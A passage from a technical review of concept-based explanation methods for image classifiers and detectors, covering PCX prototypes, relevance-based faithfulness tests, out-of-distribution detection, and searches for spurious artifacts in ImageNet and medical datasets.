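People wrote the labels in the last column after looking at the closest images. The labels are plausible, but a mixture with eight components would divide any class into eight groups, and a person can usually think of a description for each. The groups show that the network's concept scores differ between, say, white and black hens, but not that the network needs the color to recognize a hen. One of the buckeye prototypes shows whole trees with no visible chestnuts, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that such pictures could be removed from the training data or that predictions close to this prototype could carry a warning.

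Other prototypes pointed to biases. For "carton", the researchers fitted a single prototype, and its most relevant concept was the watermark with Chinese characters that Anders and colleagues had found with SpRAy. They then looked at training images far from this prototype and found a cluster of images of cats sitting in cartons, in which cat features increased the score for "carton". The network was very confident about these images, so a search for uncertain predictions would have missed them.

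When the researchers allowed eight prototypes, one of them represented the cats, so predictions that had been outliers under another setting became typical. Whether a prediction is unusual depends on the prototypes that someone has chosen to fit. The change doesn't make the cats a better reason to predict "carton".

Similar prototypes appeared in other classes. Fences were highly relevant for one group of white wolves, dogs for one group of tennis balls, and cats for one group of buckets. The concept names can be too narrow, though. One channel that was relevant for "carton" responds to thin lines in general, like the filters for white strokes in the picture of a safe, and Dreyer and colleagues suspect that it reacts to both the watermark and ordinary writing on the boxes.

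PCX also turned up wrong labels. The class "tiger cat" contained tigers, "lacewing" contained Leopard Lacewing butterflies, a different kind of insect, and "passenger car", which should contain railroad cars, also contained buses and automobiles. "Lynx" included a domestic cat breed, the Blue Lynx Ragdoll. The likely cause is that ImageNet's creators collected pictures by searching for the class names. These mistakes were common enough to form groups, so they were easier to find among the prototypes than by checking images one at a time.

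Low-resolution pictures were so common for "milk can", "Windsor tie" and "red-breasted merganser", a kind of duck, that blur became a relevant concept for these classes. When the researchers gave VGG16 a blurry picture from an unrelated collection, the network classified it as a Windsor tie. PCX failed to flag the picture as foreign because it matched a prototype that relied on blur. Comparing the picture with the prototype revealed the cause of the failure, since blur was the top concept for both.

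In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype consisted of images of soldiers whose heads were outside the picture. The network recognized the class by their uniforms, and the concept for the helmet's dome had almost no relevance. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, the random cropping and altering of training images. The padding around the airplanes also came from preparing the images.

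All classes share the same channels, so prototypes can also be compared across classes. With one prototype per class, the vectors for two birds, the brambling and the robin, had a cosine similarity of 80 percent. Both involve orange-brown color, but a spotted gray and white texture is more relevant for the brambling. The network uses the "eye" concept about equally for hens and roosters but gives more relevance to red color for roosters. Such comparisons can help explain why a network confuses two classes.

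The subject matter often requires expert knowledge. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed PCX prototypes to five gastroenterologists. The doctors recognized most of the prototypes as medical findings or anatomical landmarks but did not find the displays intuitive.

### Correct predictions with unusual reasons

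Dreyer and colleagues also used PCX to examine outliers. In four examples, the network's answer was correct but the class log-likelihood was low. In one, an ostrich stood behind a fence, which the network used as evidence, while concepts for the shape of the head were missing. In another, a stuffed eagle hung in a room, without its usual surroundings. In a third, blur was highly relevant to the prediction of an ambulance because the picture had a very low resolution.

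The fourth picture showed an orange tiger cat asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern. The concept for cat eyes had less relevance than usual because the eyes were closed, and a jaguar-like concept had more. The closest prototype was a tiger, one of the mislabeled animals in the class. PCX compared the correctly labeled cat with this prototype and classified the cat as unusual.

A low likelihood is therefore a reason to check a prediction, not evidence that the answer is wrong. Someone also has to choose the threshold for a warning. If 5 percent of the training predictions fall below it, one in twenty new predictions will need checking even if nothing has gone wrong.

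### Layers, concepts and the number of prototypes

The results depend on which layer PCX examines. In experiments on ResNet50, Fel and colleagues found that concept importance scores were more faithful toward the end of the network. Just before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so removing a concept changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution. Earlier layers have more processing between them and the output. But Anders and colleagues had found that the groups for simple artifacts, such as the border in "mountain bike" images, separated best at the pixel level. The best layer for explaining a typical prediction may therefore not be the best for finding a particular bias.

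The user must also choose a set of concepts, which can be single channels or directions. This choice can affect how many sub-strategies PCX finds, as in the earlier ruler example.

The number of prototypes has the most visible effect. With one prototype for "fireboat", the closest images all show boats spraying water, but with two or four, boats that aren't spraying water get their own prototype. For "space shuttle", four prototypes separate launches, landings and shuttles on display in a hall. Dreyer and colleagues recorded how many images moved between prototypes as they added more. Lapuschkin (2024) suggested in a talk that such tracking could reveal a hierarchy of subclasses.

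A standard Gaussian mixture gives no warning if the number is too high. The scikit-learn documentation shows a mixture with five components fitted to data with only two clusters, and it uses all five. One way to choose is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each parameter it has:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = m \log N - 2 \log \hat{L}$$

Here *m* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of vectors and *L̂* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. Lower values are better. The criterion selects the true number of components only if there is a lot of data and the data come from a Gaussian mixture, and relevance vectors may not meet either condition.

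A Bayesian version of the mixture needs only an upper limit on the number of components and can reduce the weights of superfluous ones to nearly zero, but another setting strongly affects how many remain. More fundamentally, the ideal number is "typically ill-defined in a data exploration setting", according to scikit-learn.

More prototypes also leave less data for each one, which makes the covariances unstable. For 512 concepts, a full covariance matrix contains 512 variances and 130,816 distinct covariances. If a class has 1,300 images and eight prototypes, each prototype averages about 160 images. These can vary in at most 159 independent directions, so the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least 353 others. Its determinant is therefore zero and it has no inverse, so the density formula, which uses both, can't be evaluated.

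In the extreme case, a component shrinks to a single training image. In the bird example, with three concepts, the density at the center of a component is about 63 when each standard deviation is 0.1 and about 63,000 when each is 0.01. It grows without limit as the component narrows. The algorithm maximizes the likelihood, so it can end up with a meaningless component that fits one image perfectly.

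The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. Another is to ignore the covariances between concepts, which leaves only 512 numbers per matrix but discards information about unusual combinations of concepts. PCX can also use k-means and plain distances, which need no covariances, although the mixtures did somewhat better in tests by Dreyer and colleagues. Rare strategies, which may include the most interesting biases, have the fewest images and therefore the least reliable estimates.

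### Floods and cars

In March 2026, Heydari and colleagues extended PCX from classifiers to two other kinds of network, using drone images from the flood-hit Ahr valley in Germany. PIDNet marks the flooded area of an image, and a version of the detector YOLOv6 draws boxes around cars. PCX computes one relevance vector for each marked area or box, so one image can contribute several vectors.

PIDNet first required an addition to LRP. The network has several branches, and some of its layers multiply a signal *x* from one branch by a gate *σ*(*g*), a number between 0 and 1 that another branch controls. Heydari and colleagues assigned all the relevance to the signal:

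$$y = x \cdot \sigma(g), \qquad R_x = R_y, \quad R_g = 0$$

If the signal is 4 and the gate is 0.5, the output is 2, and the signal receives all of the output's relevance. The researchers argue that this relevance already reflects the effect of the gate. However, a feature that influences the result only by opening a gate receives no relevance at this step. The flood prototypes come from a layer after the branches have merged, so the rule affects the heatmaps but not the grouping.

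Heydari and colleagues fitted ten prototypes to the 1,321 training images for floods. Three represent long, narrow floods, one represents wide flooded plains, and another represents small floods in streets. Two more have low similarity to the average and probably contain atypical cases. The most relevant concepts involved the color of the water and nearby vegetation, roads or buildings. PCX adds up relevance over all positions, so the vectors don't directly record a flood's shape. The long floods must have something else in common, perhaps the roads or vegetation beside them.

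For cars, the researchers fitted four prototypes, which correspond to the groups described in the background section. Predictions for white cars, dark cars and red ambulances relied on concepts for vehicle parts of the matching color. Predictions for the blurry vehicles, 11 percent of the training samples, made little use of the concepts the other groups shared.

These groups may differ by color largely because of the choice of layer. The layer is in the "stem", the network's first block, where channels mostly respond to simple features such as colors and edges. A deeper layer might have separated cars by type or camera angle.

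The blurry group had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average vector for cars, which Heydari and colleagues take as a sign of poor data quality. The vector points in almost the opposite direction, so features that normally count in favor of a car count against it. Another possible reason is that the network gave these cars scores below zero. For example, if relevance scores of (3, 1) add up to an output of 4, an output of −4 with the same proportions gives (−3, −1), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is −1. In that case, the fourth prototype would represent low-scoring detections more than a separate way of recognizing cars.

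The researchers propose warning users when PCX assigns a new detection to the blurry group. This is sensible, but they did not measure whether detections in that group are wrong more often than others. Their deletion experiments tested the relevance scores, not the warnings.

The paper shows one case in which PCX flagged an error, where the detector had mistaken a roof window for a white car. The most relevant concept was "white vehicle side windows", and its relevance was much higher than in the closest prototype, so PCX classified the detection as an outlier. The explanation makes sense, since a roof window looks like a car's window without the rest of the car.

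But this is a single example, from a detector pretrained on other drone pictures and then trained on only 435 images of the flood scenes. Its F1 score for cars was 0.571, so there were many errors from which to pick an example. To judge how well PCX detects errors, one would need to know what share of them it flags and how many correct detections of unusual cars it also flags.

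## Testing whether a prototype's concepts drive the prediction, 2023 to 2026

A prototype can be easy to read and still give a wrong description of the network. Researchers test whether its concepts determine the output by switching them off inside the network and measuring how the prediction changes.

### Switching concepts off and on

*Concept deletion* starts from a ranking of the concepts in one layer. Researchers set the activation of the top concept's channel to zero at every position in the image and record the network's output. They then do the same with the top two channels, the top three, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapted this test from an older one that removes pixels. When Dreyer and colleagues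 applied it to PCX a year later, they took the ranking from the closest prototype instead of from the image itself, which tests whether the prototype is a good guide to the individual image.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a bird a score of 10. The plumage contributes 4, water 3, the head 2 and a branch 1. The table shows how the score falls when the concepts are switched off in different orders.

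| Source of the order | None off | One off | Two off | Three off | All off | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own relevance (plumage, water, head, branch) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Closest prototype (water, plumage, branch, head) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5.75 |
| Activation (plumage, branch, water, head) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Random, on average | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.00 |

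The last column is the area between the curve and the original score, which measures how far the score falls on average. If *d<sub>n</sub>* is the drop after *n* deletions, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{d_0 + d_4}{2} + d_1 + d_2 + d_3\right)$$

For the first row, this is (5 + 4 + 7 + 9)/4 = 6.25. That is the best score any order can get, and the worst is 3.75, because every curve starts at 10 and ends at 0. A score is hard to interpret without a random order's score for comparison.

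*Concept insertion* starts with all the channels in the layer switched off and restores them in order of relevance. The score is the area under the rising curve. In the example, insertion gives the same result as deletion because the contributions add up. The two tests give different results when concepts are redundant, like the six filters that all responded to the watermark on the safe. If two channels detect a watermark and either is enough for the full output, deleting one doesn't change the output, but restoring one brings it back completely. *FACE* (2025) computes the same two areas from the network's accuracy instead of its class score.

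Deletion can also test one suspected reason for a prediction. In 2022, Dreyer and colleagues noticed that the detector YOLOv6 used features of dogs to detect frisbees. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. When the researchers painted over the dog in one picture, the detector missed the frisbee. They also found that surfboard detections depended more on concepts for people than person detections did on concepts for surfboards. In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard.

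### Relevance and activation on three networks

PCX builds its prototypes from relevance scores, which take more work to compute than activations. To see whether the extra computation is worthwhile, Dreyer and colleagues built prototypes from each for 20 ImageNet classes. They measured faithfulness by deletion and ran four other tests.

*Stability* measures whether different subsets of the data lead to the same prototypes. The researchers fitted five prototypes to each subset, paired the ones that matched best and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. *Sparseness* is high when a few concepts have most of the relevance, which makes a prototype easier to read. The researchers measured it by comparing each prototype with a vector that gives every concept an equal share.

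The *coverage* test uses eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of terrier, and treats each class as a known sub-strategy. The score is the percentage of held-out predictions that the method assigns to the right sub-strategy, and guessing would give 12.5. The *outlier detection* test adds five more classes from the same family and measures how well the likelihood distinguishes them from the original eight. The score is an AUC in percent, so guessing would give 50.

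The table compares relevance from LRP's epsilon rule with each channel's maximum activation. Each cell gives the score for relevance first, and higher is better throughout.

| Test | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 11.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 7.4 / 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 99.3 | 90.6 / 99.2 | 96.1 / 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 7.1 | 36.6 / 4.9 | 37.0 / 9.8 |
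| Coverage | 56.4 / 27.5 | 66.5 / 39.5 | 71.3 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 54.3 | 78.8 / 57.7 | 82.8 / 57.3 |

Relevance distinguishes the groups far better than activations do. It roughly doubles coverage for VGG16 and EfficientNet, and outlier detection with activations is only slightly better than guessing.

The gain in faithfulness is much smaller, especially for VGG16. The difference of 0.3 for that network is probably not due to chance, since both scores have a standard error of 0.07, but the activation prototypes rank the concepts nearly as well. The gain is larger for the other two networks, at 14 and 17 percent. The comparison doesn't include a random order, so it is hard to judge how good any of the rankings are in absolute terms.

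Activation prototypes are more stable, but this may not be much of an advantage. Their low sparseness shows that they spread importance almost evenly over the channels, so they are probably all similar to one another. Two nearly uniform prototypes will have a high cosine similarity even if they represent different things.

A ranking that does well in the deletion test can still separate groups poorly. On VGG16, a smoother version of LRP had the highest faithfulness, 12.6, but its coverage was only 42.3. On EfficientNet, outlier detection was 77.6 with k-means and 77.7 with the centers of the Gaussian mixtures and plain distances. Adding the mixtures' covariances raised it to 82.8, so the gain comes from knowing which concepts vary together.

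### Segmentation and detection

Relevance had a clearer advantage over activation when Dreyer and colleagues tested two segmentation networks and two object detectors in 2022. In the deletion test, the epsilon rule scored 43 to 64 percent higher than the better of two activation measures. In the insertion test, it scored 29 to 39 percent higher on three of the networks, but only about 1 percent higher on YOLOv6.

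The gap may be larger partly because these pictures often contain several objects. When a network detects a horse, the most active channels may be responding to its rider. The rankings also came from each prediction's own relevance scores, not from a prototype, so nothing was lost by averaging.

In the 2026 flood study by Heydari and colleagues, relevance clearly outperformed activation in both insertion and deletion on 100 validation images. For PIDNet, the researchers tested only the last four convolutional layers, because it is unclear how to evaluate a concept while other network branches run in parallel. For the car detector, they tested every eighth layer. They too ranked channels by each prediction's own relevance. The results support the relevance scores from which PCX built the flood and car prototypes, but the experiments didn't test the prototypes themselves.

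The best ranking also depends on how many channels researchers switch off. In the 2022 tests, plain gradients and the epsilon rule often produced the steepest fall at first. Smoother LRP rules often did better after many deletions, which the researchers attribute to these rules filtering out noisy scores. Heydari and colleagues add that the epsilon rule did best in their deletion tests, but a smoother rule usually does better when researchers compare heatmaps with an object's true position.

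### Known species as a substitute for unknown strategies

The coverage test is the closest Dreyer and colleagues come to checking whether PCX finds real sub-strategies. They used animal classes in place of sub-strategies because nobody has a list of the true sub-strategies within a class. But training rewards a network for telling a leopard from a jaguar, and not for separating flamingos in water from flamingos on land, so the flamingo groups may overlap much more.

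Relevance may also have an unfair advantage in this test. Suppose that a photograph of a leopard and one of a jaguar both produce activations of (1, 1) in two channels of the last layer. If the weights to "leopard" are 2 and 0 and those to "jaguar" are 0 and 2, the relevance scores are (2, 0) for "leopard" and (0, 2) for "jaguar", even though the activations are identical. If the researchers calculated each image's relevance for its own class, as PCX does when it fits prototypes, the scores already contained information about the correct class. Relevance scores would not contain such information about two sub-strategies of a single class, because both share one output.

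The researchers also knew there were eight groups, whereas the number of sub-strategies is unknown and some may be rare. High coverage shows that relevance vectors contain enough information to separate groups that the network treats differently, but not that the eight prototypes of a class such as "hen" correspond to eight such groups. Planting an artifact in some images of one class comes closer to the real problem, because the researchers then know which images belong together.

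### Whether more prototypes mean real divisions

Dreyer and colleagues found no significant increase in faithfulness as they added prototypes. They had expected one because, if a class contains several sub-strategies, more prototypes should describe each prediction better, and switching off the concepts of the closest prototype should lower the output faster. Coverage, outlier detection and sparseness improved, while stability declined.

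Their appendix partly explains this. When they switched off only the most relevant 10 percent of the concepts, faithfulness did increase with the number of prototypes. The benefit disappeared when they went on to switch off the rest, and a few general prototypes seemed to work better in the later stages. This resembles the results for the smoother LRP rules. A possible reason is that a prototype fitted to fewer images has less reliable averages for the many concepts that matter only a little.

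The result for the top 10 percent is some evidence that finer prototypes capture which concepts matter most for an image. It is weak evidence that the divisions between the prototypes are real, because dividing a smooth range would have the same effect. Suppose a network recognizes a bird by plumage and water, and water's share of the relevance varies evenly from 0 to 100 percent. With a single prototype of (0.5, 0.5), the order of deletion is arbitrary, and switching off the first concept removes half of the score on average. With two prototypes, at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), switching off the first concept removes three quarters on average. Faithfulness improves even though the predictions form one continuous range.

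The decline in stability supports the same conclusion. If the groups were clearly separate, different subsets of the data should produce similar prototypes, at least until there were more prototypes than groups. Smaller groups also give noisier estimates, so the decline doesn't prove that the divisions are arbitrary. But the tests don't justify treating a prototype as a separate mechanism in the network just because the mixture has a component for it.

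### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on birds will assign a bird species to a photograph of a bedroom. PCX can flag such a picture if its concept relevance vector is unlikely for the predicted class. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on networks trained on three datasets, using pictures from unrelated datasets of scenes, textures and other subjects. The table shows the average AUC in percent for three networks per dataset.

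| Method | 200 bird species | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX with Gaussians | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX with plain distances | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

The Energy method combines the scores for all classes into one number, which tends to be low for unfamiliar pictures. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a picture's activations are from those typical of each class. PCX was the best method for birds, partly because Energy failed on one network, EfficientNet, where it scored 47.7 on a collection of scenes, worse than guessing. On VGG16 and ResNet-18, Energy averaged about 95 and 96, behind PCX at 98 and 99. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Energy was slightly better than PCX.

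These are good results for a method that also explains its warnings, but they provide little evidence about sub-strategies. PCX used a single prototype per class in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons, and the ImageNet test covered only 50 of the 1,000 classes. Pictures from an unrelated dataset are much easier to recognize as unusual than a familiar object with an unfamiliar bias. PCX did not flag the blurred scene that VGG16 misclassified as a Windsor tie, because blur was a common reason for predicting that class.

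### What happens when a channel is set to zero

The deletion tests assume that setting a channel to zero removes its concept and changes nothing else. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue that such tests are unreliable because it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others. They add that the altered activations may be unlike any the network produces for real images, so its output may mean little.

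Suppose a channel's activation is always between 4 and 6, and the output rises by 2 for every unit of activation. Setting the channel to zero lowers the output by 8 to 12, which makes the channel seem very important. Setting it to 5, its average, changes the output by at most 2. Only this smaller change reflects how much the channel helps distinguish images. The rest of the drop occurs because zero is outside the channel's range.

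Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how large this problem is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Instead of zero, they set each component to the constant *a*\* that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a), M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here *M*(*X*) is the model's normal output, *M*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and 𝓛 measures the difference. A constant carries no information about the input, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from the choice of value. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero. The component's average value did less damage than zero, but still about three times as much as the best constant.

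The problem may be less severe in image networks such as VGG16, where a channel's activation is often zero when its pattern is absent. Setting one channel to zero therefore gives it a normal value, though setting half the channels in a layer to zero still produces an abnormal layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral in language models.

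The choice of replacement can also determine which explanation scores best. Suppose channel A has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.5, and channel B has an activation of 2 and a weight of 2. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting B to zero lowers it by 4, so A seems more important. But if the same amount of noise is added to each channel, B affects the output four times as much as A. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this result for pixels in linear models. Methods that multiply the input by the gradient get the best possible deletion score when pixels are replaced with zero, while methods that use the gradient alone score best when noise is added.

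In many image networks, a test that sets channels to zero favors relevance computed with the epsilon rule over activation, because that rule gives nearly the same scores as multiplying activation by gradient. Just before the output, a channel's relevance is by definition equal to the drop in the output when the channel is deleted, so good results there partly follow from how relevance is calculated. Results from earlier layers are more informative.

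Using insertion instead of deletion does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and found that the insertion ranking depended much less on the replacement value than the deletion ranking did. But 80 percent of the insertion score came from images very unlike real ones, because the test begins with an image that has no content. None of the replacements they compared both removed the information and kept the image realistic. Concept insertion also begins from an unnatural state, with an entire layer set to zero.

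In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) showed that a high insertion score can come from a different process than the original prediction. They searched for the pixel order that gives the highest insertion score, then switched off the channels that had supported the network's prediction for the intact image. Ordinary heatmaps kept 36 to 46 percent of their insertion score, while the optimized order kept 79 percent on VGG16 and 82 percent on ResNet50. With the optimized order, the network was therefore relying mostly on other channels.

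In the same experiment, setting an equal number of random channels to zero left about 99.5 percent of the score, which suggests that zeros alone did not disrupt the network. However, the random channels may have been nearly inactive already, in which case switching them off would change little. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that zeros can create unnatural states, but they preferred zeros to average activations, which can themselves act as evidence for a class and sometimes raised the score.

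Whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on what one wants to conclude. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives as its simplest example a class whose activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The new point is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use, because the output may then change as the researchers predicted for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their interventions to stay close to natural activations, which they describe as only a first step.

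Concepts that back each other up remain a problem even with a better replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested methods for finding backup components in GPT-2 small. Switching off one component at a time found them with an AUC of 0.603 when the replacement was zero and 0.753 when it was the average. A method designed to account for backups reached 0.941 to 0.974 across the four replacements tested. This suggests that deletion tests on prototypes should compare several replacement values and also switch off related concepts together.

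Kumar and Ahuja propose a test that does not alter the network. For every class, their measure, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by its stated importance, adds up the results and compares the total with the network's real score. Random importance scores made SURF's result much worse, as they should. An older measure still gave a perfect result because it did not use the importance scores.

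They then tested seven methods for discovering concepts on a ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. On a scale where 0 means the explanation reproduces the network's probabilities exactly and 1 is the worst possible result, sparse autoencoders scored 0.195 and CRAFT 0.878. Adding concepts did not reliably improve the results. SURF only works in the final layer, and the comparison did not include PCX. A complete list of channel relevances would do very well there, since the relevances add up to the output, apart from a constant. But people only see the first few concepts, which may account for little of the total, as in the flamingo example.

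## Biases that do not look unusual: the medical tests of 2025

Deletion tests measure how much a known concept matters, but they can't find a bias that nobody suspects. Most earlier search methods looked for unusual explanations, such as a small group of heatmaps unlike the rest, so they relied on biases being exceptions. If a network recognizes most melanomas by the lesion and a few by a ruler next to it, the explanations for the ruler images will be unusual, and the search will find them.

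In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) state this assumption openly. Their method looks for unusual neurons, and they warn that it may miss a bias that affects many neurons, since "it would no longer be considered anomalous".

The same problem arises with samples. Suppose that the relevance vectors of a class all lie at one of two points, one for predictions from valid evidence and one for predictions from an artifact, and that the points are a distance of 1 apart. If a share *q* of the images has the artifact, the distances from the class average are

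$$d_{\text{artifact}} = 1 - q, \qquad d_{\text{valid}} = q$$

When 5 percent of the images have the artifact, those images are 0.95 from the average and the rest are only 0.05 from it, so the artifact stands out. At 50 percent, both groups are 0.5 away, so neither stands out. At 80 percent, the images without the artifact are farther from the average, which makes the sound predictions the outliers.

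Group size also matters for algorithms that compare each point with its nearest neighbors instead of the average. Bykov and colleagues used the *local outlier factor*, which checks whether a point's surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbors, and set the number of neighbors to 20. In a tight group of more than 20 neurons, each neuron's 20 nearest neighbors all belong to the group, so none of the neurons looks unusual, however far the group is from everything else.

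A common artifact can still form its own cluster. Delzer and Bender colored half of the examples of the digit 0 red and ran SpRAy on the class. SpRAy found two distinct clusters, one for predictions based on color and one for predictions based on shape, and neither was an outlier. A person would find this bias by inspecting every cluster, but not by inspecting only the outliers.

Some biases may not even form a cluster. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" next to the hand to mark the side of the body. Because all the hands in the collection are scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's size. The researchers found this bias by looking at individual concepts with CRP, but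 no SpRAy cluster matched it. This may be because the letter's relative size changes gradually with age, leaving no clear boundary between two kinds of prediction.

### Searching among samples or among neurons

In a 2025 study in *Machine Learning*, Pahde and colleagues applied several of these searches to medical data. They looked for unusual samples, which they call the *data perspective*, and for unusual neurons or directions, which they call the *model perspective*. Both searches can start from the same table of relevance scores. For each sample, LRP scores every channel in a layer at every position. Keeping only the highest score for each channel in each sample gives a table *R* with *n* rows, one per sample, and *m* columns, one per channel.

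Each row is the concept relevance vector of one sample, and each column shows how relevant one neuron was for all the samples. The two searches compare either the rows or the columns, using the cosine distance:

$$D^{\text{data}}_{ij} = 1 - \cos(R_{i,:}, R_{j,:}), \qquad D^{\text{model}}_{ij} = 1 - \cos(R_{:,i}, R_{:,j})$$

The matrix of distances between samples has *n* × *n* entries, and the matrix of distances between neurons has *m* × *m*. For 2,000 X-rays and 512 channels, that is 4 million entries in the first and 262,144 in the second. Adding X-rays enlarges only the first matrix.

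An *embedding* then turns the matrix into a map that people can look at. For neurons, this step is

$$E = \mathrm{emb}(D^{\text{model}}), \qquad E \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times k}, \quad k \ll m$$

With *k* = 2, techniques such as UMAP give every neuron two coordinates and place similar neurons close together, as t-SNE does with heatmaps in SpRAy. People can then look for isolated groups by eye or with an algorithm such as the local outlier factor. These maps preserve close neighbors better than the gaps between distant groups, so deciding whether a group looks isolated is partly a matter of judgment.

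An invented example with four heart recordings shows how the searches can give different results. The last two recordings contain static noise, which the network uses as evidence.

| | Spike height | Spike width | Recovery wave | Static noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Recording 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recording 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Recording 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Recordings 1 and 2 are 0.03 apart, and recordings 3 and 4 are 0.01 apart, while clean recordings are at least 0.76 from noisy ones. The samples therefore form two pairs, and neither is an outlier. Among the neurons, however, the noise neuron is a clear outlier, because it is at least 0.73 from each of the three clinical neurons, which are at most 0.07 from each other.

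The sample search depends on how many samples have the artifact, while the neuron search depends on how many neurons respond to it. Pahde and colleagues point out that the neuron search also needs some redundancy in the network. If every ordinary neuron had a completely different role, none would have close neighbors and the noise neuron would not stand out.

### DORA and neurons that detect watermarks

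The distances above require relevance scores for a set of real samples, but the training data of a published network are often unavailable. DORA (data-agnostic representation analysis) works without these data. It generates images for each neuron by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to increase the neuron's activation. It then feeds these images to the network and records how strongly every neuron in the layer responds on average.

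This gives each neuron *i* a list of responses *r<sub>i</sub>*. The distance between two neurons is

$$d(i, j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

It is 0 if the images for both neurons cause the same pattern of responses, about 0.71 if the patterns are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposite. The method can also use real images, taking the most activating image from each of several parts of a dataset.

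To test the measure, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits. They checked whether five outlier detection algorithms could pick out the outputs for the digits. The average AUC was 0.76 with generated images and 0.87 with real ones, compared with 0.80 for a simple correlation between activations. A variant that compares only two neurons' responses to each other's images did better, at 0.89 and 0.90. The digits made up less than 5 percent of the outputs, so the test did not show what happens when the assumption that unwanted neurons are rare is false.

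The method also found unwanted neurons in published networks. In ResNet18, it flagged neuron 154, whose generated images resembled Chinese characters. The researchers added random Chinese characters to ordinary pictures, and the neuron distinguished the altered pictures from the originals with an AUC of 0.94. Several of its neighbors on the map reacted to the characters too.

In another network, DenseNet121, neuron 427 responds to Latin text. The algorithm missed it when set to flag the most unusual 1 percent of neurons and found it only at 3.5 percent. After the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the neuron still detected text, with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.84. This doesn't prove that the retrained network uses text for its diagnoses, because DORA measures activation, not relevance.

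A neuron can be unusual without being bad. The algorithm flagged six neurons in a CLIP network, which learns to match pictures with text. The most unusual one responded to white backgrounds, while the other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts.

### Four datasets and their artifacts

Pahde and colleagues used four medical datasets, three of which already contained artifacts. They added one artifact to each of the four, always in a single class.

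| Dataset | Samples | Task | Artifacts already present | Planted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Rulers, band-aids, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir | 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes, mainly in "no disease" | Timestamp in 10% of "disease" |
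| CheXpert (subset) | 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers, mainly with enlarged hearts | Higher brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL | 21,837 electrocardiograms | 23 heart conditions | None examined | Static noise in 50% of left ventricular hypertrophy |

Left ventricular hypertrophy is a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Each electrocardiogram in this collection has twelve ten-second signals, called leads. The static noise was a constant high value in the first second of one lead.

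The researchers trained VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer on the images, and a one-dimensional variant of ResNet50 on the heart signals. All the networks learned to use the planted artifacts. For example, when the researchers added the noise to every test recording, the network wrongly diagnosed hypertrophy in 43 percent of patients without it, up from 0 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from 96 to 94 percent, because hypertrophy is one of 23 conditions.

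They ran each search on one class at a time, because groups found in mixed classes might simply have corresponded to different diagnoses. The table shows the results for six of the artifacts. "Group" means that the samples or neurons formed a recognizable group that did not stand out as an outlier.

| Artifact | Network | Among samples | Among neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise (50%) | 1D ResNet | Group | Outliers | Prototype 1 |
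| Black circle (20%) | ResNet50 | Outliers | Outliers | Prototype 2 |
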